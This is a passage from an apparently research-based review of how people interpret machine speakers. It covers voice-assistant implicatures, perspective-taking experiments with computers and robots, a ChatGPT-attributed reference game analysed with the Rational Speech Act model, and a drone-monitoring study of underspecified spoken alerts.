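To draw an implicature from an assistant's answer, a user has to predict that the assistant will follow the maxim, not just think that it should. Suppose a user asks a voice assistant which nearby pharmacies are open, and it names only the one on Pine Street. The user knows of another on Oak Street and had thought it as likely to be open as closed. If the user predicts that the assistant will name every open pharmacy, they can conclude that the one on Oak Street is closed. They can't conclude this if they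 think only that the assistant *ought* to name them all, because it may have failed to do so.

Let *c* be the probability that the assistant would have named the Oak Street pharmacy if it were open. Assuming that the assistant never names a closed one, Bayes' rule gives:

P(Oak Street open | not named) = (1 − *c*) / (2 − *c*)

If *c* is 0.95, the chance that the pharmacy is open falls from 50% to about 5%. If *c* is 0.5, it falls only to 33%, and if *c* is zero it stays at 50%. The calculation doesn't include the user's views about what the assistant ought to do, though those views affect how annoyed the user will be if they walk past Oak Street and find the pharmacy open.

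Two participants in the Alexa study show the difference. The one who asked about bananas said "There should've been more", which states a norm. This participant already knew of other kinds and did not conclude that all bananas are red. Another participant asked three times, in different words, who held the home run record for the Seattle Mariners baseball team. Alexa failed each time, and the participant began to think that the statistic might not exist. It does exist, but she was relying on a mistaken prediction that Alexa would have found the answer if there were one.

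The guesses in the typed conversations involve only comparative predictions. Participants knew that one of their two partners was an AI, so the odds were even at the start. To guess that the irrelevant partner was the AI, they needed only to believe that AIs are irrelevant more often than people are. A participant might believe, for example, that AIs give irrelevant replies 5% of the time and people 1%. That participant would still expect 95% of an AI's replies to be relevant, and would have good reason to draw inferences from them.

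Jacquet and colleagues suggest that participants replied slowly to irrelevant messages because the messages were so far from what they expected. If so, participants still expected relevance from a partner they knew might be an AI, even though chatbots of the time often lost track of a conversation after a couple of messages.

### Users who change their approach

Outside the laboratory, people do not follow a single set of rules with machines. In *Let's Chat*, Soper, Pacquetet and colleagues (2022) analysed 8,650 spoken conversations between American users and a "socialbot", a chatbot built for casual conversation as part of Amazon's Alexa Prize contest. Users responded to about 21% of the bot's yes-or-no questions without saying "yes" or "no". When the bot said that it ordered food online and asked whether the user did too, one user answered, "I do drive through", which implies no. Soper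 and colleagues conclude that users assume the bot can follow an implicature as easily as a person can.

The 21% probably overstates this, because a user who ignores a question will also leave out "yes" and "no", and users often ignored the bot. In 9.3% of cases they ignored its opening question about how their day was going and started a new topic. They changed the subject abruptly in 4% of their turns, and their median turn was three words long, compared with 21 for the bot. Soper and colleagues note that this behaviour might seem hostile if directed at a person, but that users may think it means nothing to a bot designed to carry on regardless. Users can therefore demand relevance from a machine without feeling obliged to be relevant themselves, which fits the idea behind Priority better than the complaints about interruptions do. *Making sense together* (Rappa, Tang and Cooper, 2026),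 a study of ten pupils in Western Australia, found that schoolchildren also broke the maxims when they discussed poetry with ChatGPT.

In 38.9% of the socialbot conversations, users said "Alexa", the word that activates the voice assistant. They tended to do this after an unsatisfactory reply, when they gave up on ordinary conversation and went back to giving commands. Soper and colleagues conclude that the norms for talking to socialbots are "still being actively negotiated".

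In a smaller study, *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot*, Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin (2025) asked 32 Hungarian university students to chat in English on three consecutive days with BlenderBot, a Meta chatbot that runs on a language model. Their conversations grew from an average of 30 turns on the first day to 39 on the third. Dombi and colleagues report that students often left without saying goodbye after the bot said something irrelevant or contradicted itself. One left when BlenderBot, asked about the weather in Atlanta, added the population of the metropolitan area.

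It is unclear how many of these exits were reactions to a broken maxim. Sixty-eight of the 96 conversations ended without a goodbye, and Dombi and colleagues don't count how many of those followed a violation. Students ended a chat by typing a command, so leaving without a goodbye may have been the easy default, and nobody asked them why they left.

The transcripts are more useful for showing how students changed their approach when an assumption failed. On the first day, BlenderBot praised the length of a famous hiking trail, and one student replied that he or she disliked the trail because of its length. BlenderBot missed the irony and kept talking about the trail, and the student quit. On the third day, after more hints had failed, the same student asked directly to change the subject, and the bot did.

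Another student asked BlenderBot, "Cat got your tongue?" The bot replied that this was exactly what had happened and that it was very angry with its cat. The student answered, "Okay, that was a good one." To take the reply as a joke, the student had to assume that BlenderBot knew the idiom and was misreading it on purpose, as a listener would if a friend had said the same thing. The bot then complained about the cat again and said it would have to get a new one, and the student ended the chat.

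## Whose viewpoint people assume when a computer or robot is the partner

Suppose two people sit on opposite sides of a table with a stapler at each end, and one of them says, "Give me the stapler on the right." The speaker could mean either person's right. Psychologists call the listener's reading *egocentric* if they hand over the stapler on their own right, assuming that the speaker has already allowed for the difference in viewpoint. In an *other-centred* reading, the listener adapts to the speaker by working out which side is the speaker's right.

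The choice therefore gives indirect evidence of which party the listener expects to adapt. It requires the listener to guess what the speaker has done, which a complaint about a bad answer does not. The usual explanation is Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's 1986 principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that partners try to keep their combined effort low, so one does more when the other seems less able. A listener who thinks a computer cannot picture the table from the other side should adopt the computer's viewpoint, while a listener who thinks it can has less reason to.

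### More effort for a computer than for a person

Duran, Dale and Kreuz (2011), in *Listeners invest in an assumed other's perspective despite cognitive cost*, played people recorded requests for one of two identical objects on a virtual table. The listener's and partner's seats changed from trial to trial. Some participants believed the partner was a real person, and others a computer simulation.

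Many participants took the partner's viewpoint even though it slowed their responses. These other-centred responses became slower as the partner's seat moved from 0 to 90 to 180 degrees away from the participant's own, mostly when the request used "left" or "right" rather than "front" or "back". More participants were other-centred when they believed the partner was a computer, and 52% of that group responded mainly from its viewpoint. Duran and colleagues concluded that people put in more of the effort when their partner seems less able to contribute. *Pooling the ground* offers a similar explanation, that a live partner could take the listener's viewpoint or ask a clarifying question.

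### The opposite result ten years later

In 2021, Loy and Demberg used a similar task and found the reverse (*Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication*, 2023). Their participants were also listeners, although later summaries sometimes say they gave the descriptions. They heard requests and dragged objects across a virtual table to a partner who sat either beside them or opposite. The requests used "left" and "right" in one experiment and "front" and "back" in another. In a third experiment, run in 2022, every partner was a computer. Half the participants saw an old-fashioned start-up window and heard a crude synthetic voice, while the rest saw a modern window and heard a better voice.

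The table shows how many participants responded mainly from one viewpoint when the partner sat opposite. The rest mixed the two.

| Wording | Partner | Own viewpoint | Partner's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left/right | Person | 108 of 134 (81%) | 13% |
| Left/right | Computer | 125 of 140 (89%) | 9% |
| Front/back | Person | 8 of 99 (8%) | 86% |
| Front/back | Computer | 38 of 121 (31%) | 64% |
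| Both | Basic computer | 53 of 138 (38%) | 22% |
| Both | Modern computer | 88 of 146 (60%) | 13% |

With "front" and "back", the share of listeners who kept to their own viewpoint was 23 percentage points higher when the partner was a computer (p < .001). The difference with "left" and "right" was smaller and less certain (p = .06). The share of egocentric listeners was 22 points higher with the modern computer than with the basic one (p < .001). Loy and Demberg also analysed individual responses and found a significant effect of the partner in all three experiments. However, that analysis included trials on which the listener and partner sat side by side, where choosing the object from one's own viewpoint is the correct answer, and the effect was no clearer when they sat opposite each other. The counts of listeners are therefore easier to interpret.

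The person and computer partners differed in more than their labels. The person's requests came from a human speaker and included an "um" at the start of the session, while the computer's came from a speech synthesiser. In the left/right experiment, Loy and Demberg also excluded 175 of the 524 people they recruited. Those 175 suspected that the partner or the interaction was not genuine, so the remaining participants may have been unusually trusting.

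### Robots that need directions

Studies of robots have also produced conflicting results, but in most of them the participant was the speaker. In the early 2000s, Moratz, Fischer and Tenbrink asked people to direct a robot towards objects on the floor. Participants almost always spoke from the robot's viewpoint, and in related work by Fischer some got up from their chairs to line themselves up with it. They gave some instructions from their own viewpoint when the robot could talk, but hardly any when it could not.

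Carlson, Skubic and colleagues found a different pattern in 2014. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Older adults don’t speak 'robot,' study finds*, 64 older adults gave directions for fetching an object in a simulated home, either to a robot or to a person named Brian. They tended to use Brian's viewpoint when talking to him, but their own when talking to the robot. They also used fewer words with the robot and tended to tell it where the object was, such as on the table by the bed, whereas they gave Brian step-by-step directions.

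In *Do People Regard Robots as Human-Like Social Partners?*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2021) asked 64 university students to describe the location of one of four identical objects to an imaginary partner, whom a text label identified as a robot or a human collaborator. The descriptions mostly used the partner's viewpoint, averaging 0.73 on a scale from −1 (always the speaker's viewpoint) to 1 (always the partner's), with no reliable difference between robot and human partners.

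These studies differ in more than their dates. As Xiao, Xu and colleagues point out, the early robots resembled a dog, an insect or a box, and the early participants were German, whereas many later participants were American. The setting ranged from a tabletop to a house. The type of instruction probably matters too. People steering something that moves have reason to use its viewpoint, as a passenger does when telling a driver to turn left. That convention could explain much of the early result, even if participants did not have a low opinion of robots.

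People also seem to take a robot's viewpoint less automatically than a person's. Earlier experiments had found that people register what another person can see even when they don't need to. Xiao, Fan and colleagues, in *People Do not Automatically Take the Level-1 Visual Perspective of Humanoid Robot Avatars*, found no such effect with humanoid robots. This counts against the idea that people apply all their social habits to machines.

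### A tool or a partner

*Audience Design and Egocentrism in Reference Production during Human-Computer Dialogue* (Peña et al., 2023) suggests that the machine's role matters as well as its ability. Participants named objects on a grid so that a partner could pick them out. Some squares were visible to both parties and others only to the participant. If the target is a small bone and the partner can also see a larger one, "the small bone" is helpful. If only the participant can see the larger bone, "the bone" is enough, and adding "small" shows that the participant's private view has affected the description.

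According to the summary in *Capable but not cooperative?* (Mayn, Loy and Demberg, 2024), participants were more likely to consider a human partner's view than a computer's, but the difference disappeared when the experimenters stressed that the computer was a collaborator with a shared goal, separate from the system running the experiment. *IJHCS article published!* (2023), the researchers' announcement, describes this as a contrast between seeing the computer as a tool and as a partner in dialogue.

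The new description may have changed what participants believed the computer could see, as well as what they believed about its goals. If they thought their partner was the same machine that displayed the grid, they could reasonably have assumed it knew about every object, so saying "small" would make sense. Once they learned that the partner was separate, they had a reason to treat the hidden squares as hidden from it. The change in their speech therefore doesn't show on its own that a shared goal made the difference.

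In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) reused the task to test whether a computer's hesitations affect how people speak to it. They analysed data from 56 people, 30 of whom heard a fluent synthetic voice and 26 a voice that said "uh" and "um". Participants used "small" far more often when there was a larger object of the same kind, even if only they could see it. The odds of using it were about twice as high when the computer could see the larger object too (a difference of 0.68 in log-odds, 95% interval 0.02 to 1.39). The same kind of estimate gives a ratio of about eight for the study by Peña and colleagues (9.96 − 7.88 = 2.08 in log-odds). Speakers therefore took some account of the computer's view but were also influenced by their own.

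Ratings of the fluent computer's competence and dependability fell during the task, while ratings of the hesitant one stayed about the same, so a partner model can change within a short session. But the hesitations had no clear effect on how people described the objects, so a change in perceived competence need not produce a measurable change in behaviour.

### Do people now expect machines to adapt?

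Loy and Demberg attribute the conflict between their results and those of 2011 to a change in expectations. They suggest that people used to adapt to the computer's viewpoint because they thought it could not adapt to theirs, and that they began to leave this to computers as computers improved. The difference between the basic and modern computers supports this explanation, because both groups did the same task at the same time. The explanation also fits the earlier finding that people reuse a computer's words more often when it seems basic.

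But higher expectations would not be enough to reverse the result. If people had merely come to think that computers adapt as well as humans do, the difference between the two partners should have disappeared. To produce the opposite difference, participants must have thought a computer *more* likely than a person to adapt, or had some other reason to keep their own viewpoint. Let *q* be the probability, in the listener's opinion, that the speaker has used the listener's viewpoint. Let *k* be the loss of accuracy that the listener would accept to avoid the effort of switching. An egocentric reading is right with probability *q* and an other-centred one with probability 1 − *q*, so the listener should keep their own viewpoint when

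*q* > 1 − *q* − *k*, or equivalently *q* > (1 − *k*)/2

*q* has to exceed 50% if *k* is zero, but only 40% if *k* is 0.2. People might therefore be more egocentric with a computer because they expect more of it (a higher *q*) or because they care less about getting its request right (a higher *k*).

Loy and Demberg did not ask participants how likely each partner was to adapt, but they found that people responded faster to the computer than to the person, by about a third in the left/right experiment. This was true even when the two parties sat side by side and the request was unambiguous. People might have taken less care with the computer. That would not easily explain the difference between the basic and modern computers, since people responded no faster to the modern one. Expectations may therefore explain differences between computers, while something else contributes to the difference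 between a computer and a person.

People may also think that a machine *ought* to adapt to its user, whatever its abilities. This belief resembles the maxim of Priority that the Alexa researchers proposed, under which humans take precedence over AI. It would also fit Peña and colleagues' result, because calling the computer a collaborator makes it less like a servant without making it any more capable.

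Evidence from individual differences is mixed. Xiao, Xu and colleagues found that people who tend to attribute human qualities to things were less likely to take the robot's viewpoint (r = −.42). They suggest that these people credit robots with more ability. But participants' ratings of their partner, including its intelligence, did not predict which viewpoint they used. If beliefs about ability determine the choice, general ratings of intelligence may be too crude to capture those beliefs.

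Differences between the tasks make the historical comparison harder still. When Loy and Demberg replaced "left" and "right" with "front" and "back", the share of egocentric listeners fell by 73 points with a human partner and 58 points with a computer. Both drops were much larger than any effect of the partner. People find left and right harder to tell apart than front and back, so adopting another person's viewpoint takes more effort.

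Even the deliberately outdated computer did not reproduce the 2011 result. Only 22% of its listeners were mainly other-centred, compared with 52% in the earlier study. Loy and Demberg suggest several possible reasons. The earlier task had 20 trials with different viewpoints instead of eight, so participants had more chance to notice the ambiguity and adjust. It also included partners at 90 degrees, whose viewpoint is easier to adopt. By 2022, people may also have expected more even of a basic computer.

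As Loy and Demberg point out in defence of their explanation, these differences could easily have changed the overall number of egocentric listeners, but would less obviously reverse the effect of the partner. The voices may be an exception, since Duran and colleagues used only instructions to distinguish the person from the computer. A hesitant human voice might have encouraged listeners to be accommodating, although the later experiment on hesitations found no clear effect of that kind in speakers.

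A real change over time is plausible, but these studies can't establish it. The 2014 robot study appeared only three years after the work by Duran and colleagues, and its results already suggested the opposite. The strongest test would be to repeat the 2011 task with the same voices, wording and number of trials. Loy and Demberg predict that people will become more egocentric with computers as AI improves. They collected all their data before the release of ChatGPT, so their results are weak evidence of how people treat current chatbots.

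### Choosing a viewpoint is not drawing an implicature

Most of the robot studies and the grid tasks measure what people say to a machine. That is a poor guide to what they infer from its words, as is their politeness towards it. The experiments with listeners come closer to testing implicature, but "the stapler on the right" does not *implicate* either viewpoint, because the listener has to settle whose right is meant before knowing which stapler the speaker has asked for. An egocentric response is also ambiguous evidence that listeners presume cooperation. They may trust the machine to have adapted to their viewpoint, or they may simply not care about getting its request right.

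Viewpoint can still affect an implicature. If a robot says "some" and the listener thinks it can see only one room, the listener has no reason to infer "not all" about the whole house. Katsos, Gonzales de Linares and colleagues argue in *Perspective-taking in deriving implicatures* (2023) that the listener's own perspective also matters when people interpret one another. To test whether people draw such inferences from machines, an experiment needs a message whose interpretation depends on what the speaker could have said instead. Mayn, Loy and Demberg used such messages in a reference game, where they were attributed to ChatGPT.

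## The reference game with messages attributed to ChatGPT

Mayn and colleagues tested whether people draw implicatures from a chatbot's messages. In their game, listeners often have to consider what else the speaker could have sent to understand a message fully. The researchers told 40 participants that ChatGPT had chosen the messages. These participants drew the inference less strongly than people in an earlier study, who believed that the messages came from another adult. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, they rated ChatGPT as very capable of choosing its messages well.

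### Three objects and four messages

Each screen showed three objects, such as a red square, a red circle and a green triangle, and a message that supposedly referred to one of them. The sender could send only four messages: "red", "green", "circle" and "triangle". Participants knew there was no message for "square" or "blue". They divided 100 points among the objects according to how likely each was to be the one ChatGPT meant.

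Suppose the message is "red", which fits both the square and the circle. If ChatGPT had meant the circle, it could have sent "circle", which fits nothing else on the screen. If it meant the square, "red" was its only option. A listener who expects ChatGPT to send the clearest message available should therefore give most of the points to the square, the *target* on this screen.

This reasoning resembles inferring "not all" from "some", with "circle" in place of "all". In the game, however, the sender always knows which object it has to pick out, and the four messages are equally easy to send, so the listener mainly has to judge whether the sender would choose the more helpful message. A low opinion of the machine's factual knowledge therefore could not explain a weaker inference here.

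Mayn and colleagues gave participants a short description of ChatGPT and a sample of its output, an answer about desserts to try in Paris. They named the version as ChatGPT 3.5, which accepted only text, so they told participants that it had worked from a written description of each screen, and they showed an example beside the pictures. The example included an instruction to send a message that would let an "interpreter" identify a particular object, and it specified that the interpreter knew which four messages were available. Participants also played the sender for three rounds, to make sure they understood that they could send only the available messages.

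Only eight of the 24 trials required the inference. In 12, the message fitted only one object, and in the other four it fitted two identical objects, so no reasoning could separate them. At the end, participants saw one of the eight inference trials again and explained in writing how they had divided the points.

### How many points the target should get

The *Rational Speech Act model*, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, expresses Grice's idea of cooperation as a calculation about probabilities. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025), in *Beliefs About the Speaker’s Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, describe how it applies to this game:

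1. A literal listener divides the probability equally among the objects that a message fits. "Red" gives the square and the circle 1/2 each, and "circle" gives the circle 1.
2. An informative speaker favours messages that would lead the literal listener to the right object.
3. A pragmatic listener assumes that the message came from an informative speaker and uses Bayes' rule to work back to the object.

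The formula for the speaker is:

P(message | object) ∝ exp(α × [log *L*(object | message) − cost])

*L* is the literal listener's probability, and the cost is the effort of sending the message. The parameter α, often called rationality, measures how strongly the speaker favours the better message.

Mayn and colleagues did not calculate a predicted score for ChatGPT, but we can do so if we arbitrarily set α to 1 and all costs to zero, and treat the objects as equally likely. A speaker who means the red circle then chooses between "red" and "circle" in the ratio 1/2 to 1, and so sends "red" one time in three. A speaker who means the red square always sends "red". The probability that "red" refers to the square is therefore 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75%.

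Other assumptions about the speaker change only one number in this calculation. Let *h* be the probability that a speaker who means the red circle would send the helpful message, "circle". Then:

P(red square | "red") = 1 / (2 − *h*)

| How the speaker chooses | *h* | Points for the red square |
|---|---|---|
| Always sends the vaguer message | 0 | 50 |
| Picks any true message at random | 1/2 | 67 |
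| Favours the clearer message (α = 1) | 2/3 | 75 |
| Favours it more strongly (α = 2) | 4/5 | 83 |
| Always sends the clearest message | 1 | 100 |

A random speaker isn't trying to help, but its "red" is still twice as likely to mean the square as the circle. It sends "red" every time it means the square and only half the time it means the circle. A literal listener, who never considers the speaker, would give the square 50.

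### Lower than for an adult, about the same as for a child

When the message fitted only one object, participants gave that object nearly all the points, so they evidently understood the game and trusted ChatGPT to name a feature the object really had. In the eight critical trials, they gave the target an average of 60.4 points.

For comparison, Mayn and colleagues used two groups from the study of adult and child speakers, in which other people had played the same game. One group believed the sender was an adult who had taken part in an earlier experiment, and the other believed it was a four-year-old at a local kindergarten. The researchers later repeated that study with larger groups. The table also shows how many participants described the inference in their written explanations, and how many said they had guessed between the two possible objects.

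| Supposed sender | Participants | Average points for the target | Described the inference | Guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40 | 60.4 | 28% | 50% |
| Adult, first study | 40 | 70.8 | 44% | 41% |
| Child, first study | 40 | 56.8 | 15% | 59% |
| Adult, repeat | 80 | 70.7 | 48% | 41% |
| Child, repeat | 80 | 62.2 | 34% | 44% |

The difference between ChatGPT and the adult appeared almost entirely in the critical trials. In Mayn and colleagues' statistical model, it was about ten points in those trials (5.37 + 4.91) and less than half a point when the message fitted only one object (5.37 − 4.91). Participants therefore did not distrust ChatGPT's messages in general.

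Mayn and colleagues also concluded that people interpreted ChatGPT's messages slightly more pragmatically than the child's, but this difference did not replicate. In the first study, participants read that the child had pretended to be a scientist sending messages to an alien, and they may have doubted that anyone would talk to an alien in the usual way. The repeat study removed the alien and added a photograph of a four-year-old, and the child's score rose to 62.2.

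In her doctoral dissertation, *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, Mayn (2026) compared the ChatGPT group with these larger samples. She found no reliable difference between ChatGPT and the child. The difference between ChatGPT and the adult remained, and her estimates imply that it was about 8.5 points larger in the critical trials than in trials with only one possible answer (95% interval about 1.6 to 15.4). The discount could therefore be anything from very small to substantial.

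### Half of the participants guessed

Participants gave the target an average of 60.4 points. They should have given it 67 even if they thought ChatGPT picked true messages at random, so at least some of them either thought it less helpful than that or miscalculated. Many seem to have noticed that two objects fitted the message and reasoned no further.

Their explanations support this. Twenty of the 40 said they guessed, and their scores averaged about 50. Eleven described the inference, and another three described it but doubted that ChatGPT could reason that way. The average of 60.4 therefore combines people who split the points evenly with people who clearly favoured the target.

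The ChatGPT label probably did not cause most of the guessing. About 41% of participants also guessed when they believed that the sender was an adult, and they are unlikely to have thought that adults can't choose a clear message. Franke and Degen found a similar group of literal listeners in 2016, in the experiment on which this game is based. At the 41% rate, 16 or 17 of the 40 people in the ChatGPT group would have guessed anyway, so the label may account for only three or four of the guesses.

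A score of 50 also does not prove that a participant ignored the speaker. Someone might decide that ChatGPT picks messages at random and then wrongly assume that this makes the two objects equally likely. An experiment in *People do not engage in ad-hoc reasoning about alternative messages* suggests that this mistake would be very common. Mayn, Duff and colleagues told participants that the sender was a simple program called "basic_message_picker", which chose at random among the true messages, and had them practise choosing messages as the program would.

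Of the 79 people in the analysis, at least 65% in every group consistently gave the target about 50 points. Only one consistently gave it about 67 in the first half of the experiment. Before the second half, some participants practised listing every message that was true of each object. They learned to do this with 95% accuracy, but most still gave the target 50, so they knew which messages were available but did not use them to work out the probabilities. Only five of the 79 people gave the target about 67 in the second half, and two of those had not had the practice.

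The result is consistent with the 1991 experiments with random programs, but a few participants could not stop assuming that the program was trying to be clear. One objected that it "doesn't make much logical sense to choose green" for a green triangle when "triangle" was available. Mayn and colleagues take this as a sign that people find it easier to look for a speaker's intention than to weigh the probabilities of different messages. As in 1991, the experiment had no comparison group in which a person chose at random.

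A reviewer of the random-program experiment pointed out that participants might expect the sender to refer to the circle twice as often as the square, because there are two messages for the circle and only one for the square. That expectation would exactly cancel the evidence from "red" and make 50 the correct answer. Mayn and colleagues doubt that many people made such a complicated assumption.

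Participants might also think that the sender always names the colour if it can. One person in the child study allowed a 25% chance that the child had gone entirely by colour. "Red" would then not help participants work out which red object the sender meant. But a shape would identify the object, because such a sender would say "triangle" only if the triangle were blue, and blue had no message. Participants who thought ChatGPT was choosing the messages gave similar scores after colours and shapes, so few of them can have reasoned this way.

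### Unable, unwilling or not worth the effort

In the questionnaire, participants saw a screen from the sender's side, on which ChatGPT had to identify a green triangle when there was also a blue one, so "green" would work but "triangle" would not. When asked how ChatGPT would decide, 25 of the 40 participants described a process of elimination that led to the clear message. Others simply expressed confidence, and one wrote that "ChatGPT is a master at this". The researchers then explained the reasoning and asked how likely it was that ChatGPT could do it. The average answer was 4.05 out of 5. Most of those who gave ChatGPT the top rating had given the target low scores in the game.

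This mismatch explains the title of Mayn and colleagues' paper, *Capable but not cooperative?* They suggest that participants may have believed that ChatGPT *could* find the most helpful message, but not that it *would* send it. This suggestion fits Peña and colleagues' finding that speakers took more account of a computer's view once they thought of it as a collaborator. In her dissertation, Mayn again favours perceived cooperativeness as the explanation for the ChatGPT result, but attributes the child's low scores to doubts about ability.

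The scores cannot distinguish doubt about whether ChatGPT tries to help from doubt about whether it is able to. Suppose a listener thinks ChatGPT tries to be helpful with probability *w*, can find the clearest message with probability *a*, and otherwise picks a true message at random. Then *h* = (1 + *wa*)/2, so the answer depends only on the product *wa*. A listener should give the target 78 points whether they think ChatGPT is very able but only half likely to try (*a* = 0.9, *w* = 0.5) or eager but only half likely to succeed (*a* = 0.5, *w* = 0.9).

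The case for "not cooperative" therefore rests on the questionnaire, which asked participants only about ChatGPT's ability, not whether they thought it was trying to help. Only three people expressed doubts about ChatGPT in their explanations, and they doubted that it could do the reasoning. Participants had also read ChatGPT's supposed instructions, which told it to help the interpreter find the object. Anyone who believed that ChatGPT understood and followed these instructions had good reason to expect a helpful message.

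The high ratings may not show what participants believed during the game, either. Participants gave them just after the researchers had explained the correct reasoning, so people who had never thought of it were judging ChatGPT on a puzzle whose answer they had only just learned. The 25 written answers came before the explanation, but the puzzle is easier for the sender, who can directly compare two messages for the same object, than for the listener, who must first think of a message that nobody sent. Mayn and colleagues accept that this probably explains part of the mismatch. A participant could have thought highly of ChatGPT throughout and still split the points evenly because the inference never came to mind.

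Mayn and colleagues also consider motivation. Working out why a speaker chose one message over another takes effort, and people may make that effort more readily for another person, whose reasoning they can compare with their own. In the study of children and adults, they suggest that listeners can either stop at a message's literal meaning or reason more deeply when they expect that to be worthwhile. Mayn proposes in her dissertation that a model should let the same listener switch between the two. Such a model could produce any score from 50 to 100, whereas a model in which every listener reasons correctly about a speaker somewhere between random and ideal cannot produce a score below 67.

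Both low effort and doubt about the speaker may have played a part. Low effort would explain why fewer people described the inference with ChatGPT than with an adult (28% against 48%). Among people who did describe it, those in the ChatGPT group gave the target fewer points, which doubt about the speaker would explain. But only 11 people in the ChatGPT group described the inference, too few to show how much each factor contributed.

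The distinction matters outside the laboratory. If people draw weaker inferences from machines because they suspect that machines aren't cooperative, they are likely to keep doing so when the answer is important. If they are just making less effort, the gap between machines and human speakers should shrink when they have something at stake. The owner of the files in the earlier example might then skim a routine status message from the backup program, but think hard about the word "some" after a server has failed.

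### How far the comparison can be trusted

Mayn and colleagues recruited the ChatGPT group separately and compared it with data they already had, rather than randomly assigning people to ChatGPT or an adult sender. The adult scores of 70.8 and 70.7 suggest that the game gives stable results, so a chance difference in recruitment probably does not explain the whole ten-point gap. The more serious concern is that the groups read different instructions. For example, only the ChatGPT group read about a written version of the task, which may have made the exchange seem more remote.

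Small changes to the instructions can affect the results of this game. Before repeating the child study, the researchers tried a version that said only that the messages came from a four-year-old, without an alien or a photograph. In that version, the scores for the child and the adult did not clearly differ. Mayn and colleagues conclude that people need a vivid idea of the speaker before they adjust to it. The description of ChatGPT may have provided one, in which case the result depends on that description as well as on the name.

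The experiment is also an early one, which Mayn dates to November 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release. Participants rated their experience of using ChatGPT at 2.08 out of 5 on average, and their knowledge of the underlying technology at 1.33. Mayn and colleagues do not report whether the more experienced participants drew stronger inferences. The result is best read as evidence of how people with little experience of chatbots regarded an early chatbot.

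Mayn and colleagues suggest that people may assume programmers have built viewpoint-taking into a system that gives spatial directions. That would fit Loy and Demberg's finding that listeners left more of this work to a modern computer. ChatGPT, by contrast, had to work out an unfamiliar game on the spot. If this explanation is right, people who have since watched chatbots handle many new tasks may no longer see a difference. But regular users have also seen chatbots give long, unhelpful answers, so experience need not raise their expectations.

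No one appears to have repeated the game with a later chatbot, and Mayn's dissertation reanalyses data from the original 40 participants. A new study could randomly assign participants to an adult or chatbot sender, give both groups matching instructions, and ask what they expect of the sender before they play. Mayn and colleagues suggest making the exchange more direct, for example by telling participants that ChatGPT is composing its messages in real time or by having it address them. If the discount arose because participants didn't see ChatGPT as cooperative, these changes should reduce the discount.

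### "Some" and "not all" from an AI

The most direct test would have participants read an ordinary sentence, such as "Some of the files were backed up", attributed to either a person or an AI, and say whether all the files were backed up. No published experiment appears to have done this. *Speaker effects in language comprehension* (2024), a review of how a speaker's identity affects understanding, notes that researchers have studied how people interact with artificial agents much more than how people comprehend the agents' language.

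Two related studies each cover part of the question. *How speaker cooperation and knowledge prime scalar implicatures* (2025) finds that the speaker's cooperative attitude and knowledge both affect whether people infer "not all" from "some", but it does not involve an AI. *How humans process language (they think) is machine generated*, a preprint, does use an AI label. In its first experiment, people believed the literal content of sentences they thought an AI had generated, even if they considered the source unreliable. But believing the literal content is different from drawing an implicature. A reader could accept an AI's statement that some files have copies and still form no opinion about whether the others do.

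The ChatGPT result may overstate how much people discount the inference from "some" to "not all" when the speaker is a chatbot. No established custom links "red" to the square in the game, so participants had to work out the connection themselves, and a lack of effort or confidence would directly weaken their answers. If the inference from "some" is partly customary, as critics of Grice's derivation maintain, it could survive doubts about the speaker that weakened the one in the game. Mayn and colleagues similarly suggest, in discussing the random program, that people may be better at considering alternatives that are familiar words.

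Real sentences would also let participants doubt what the speaker knows, which the game prevents, so an experiment would need to vary both what the AI supposedly knows and whether the speaker is an AI. One group might read that the system had checked every file, and another that it had checked only a few. If the discount persisted when both the person and the AI had checked every file, doubts about the AI's knowledge could not explain it.

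## Incomplete spoken alerts from an AI assistant in a drone-monitoring task

Half of the participants in the ChatGPT game guessed, perhaps because little depended on their answers. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) tested incomplete messages in a task where people had to understand them quickly. Participants monitored four drones with help from a voice assistant that left out words they had to infer. They nearly always worked out which problem an alert referred to, and they detected more problems than people whose assistant named every problem in full.

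The experiment is unusual because it studies the human side of such an exchange. Das and colleagues cite Wang and Liu's 2026 review of 51 studies on pragmatics in human-computer interaction, which found that researchers have concentrated on how well language models, chatbots and robots handle implied meaning. Researchers have given much less attention to what human listeners contribute.

### Four drones and 24 numbers

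Each participant watched a grid of 24 numbers, with six readings (such as battery level and altitude) for each of four delivery drones. The numbers changed every 2.25 seconds, and a reading became critical when it crossed a set threshold. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds, during which three or four readings became critical, and participants had to click every one. No colours or flashes marked the critical readings, so participants had to spot them themselves or understand an alert.

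Before each scene, participants received a briefing on some of the problems to come. It covered about 75% of them in ten of the 20 scenes and about 30% in the other ten. Of the 114 participants, 58 worked with the "pragmatic planner" assistant and 56 with the "baseline" assistant. Neither group knew that the other assistant existed.

The baseline named both the drone and the reading, as in "drone 3, battery low", and reported problems in the order they arose. When too little time remained for a full alert, it beeped. The planner could shorten an alert to "battery low", or name only the drone, if the participant should have been able to fill in the rest from the briefing. A full alert lasted 2.8 seconds on average and an underspecified one 1.7 seconds, so each omission left more time for other alerts. The table shows what the two assistants did in one scene, with the problems in the order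 they arose.

| Problem | In the briefing? | Planner | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1, battery | Yes | Named the reading only | Named in full |
| Drone 3, wind speed | Yes | No alert | Named in full |
| Drone 3, distance | No | Named in full | No alert |
| Drone 4, altitude | Yes | Named the reading only | No alert |

The baseline used up its time on two problems that participants already expected, then beeped. The planner never mentioned the wind speed and had time to name the one problem missing from the briefing.

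The planner in *Planning Ahead with RSA* (Das, Duff and colleagues, 2026) uses the Rational Speech Act model and is not a chatbot. The researchers tested it on simulated listeners. For the experiment with people, they recorded alerts for each scene in advance, and everyone in a group heard the same ones.

### How well people completed the alerts

After an underspecified alert, the participant's first click was correct 92.7% of the time. Das and colleagues compare this with the 29.0% they calculate for a listener who relies on the message alone. "Battery low", for example, fits four readings, so a random pick among them would usually be wrong. By the end of the scene, participants had clicked a correct reading for 95.3% of underspecified alerts and 97.9% of full ones.

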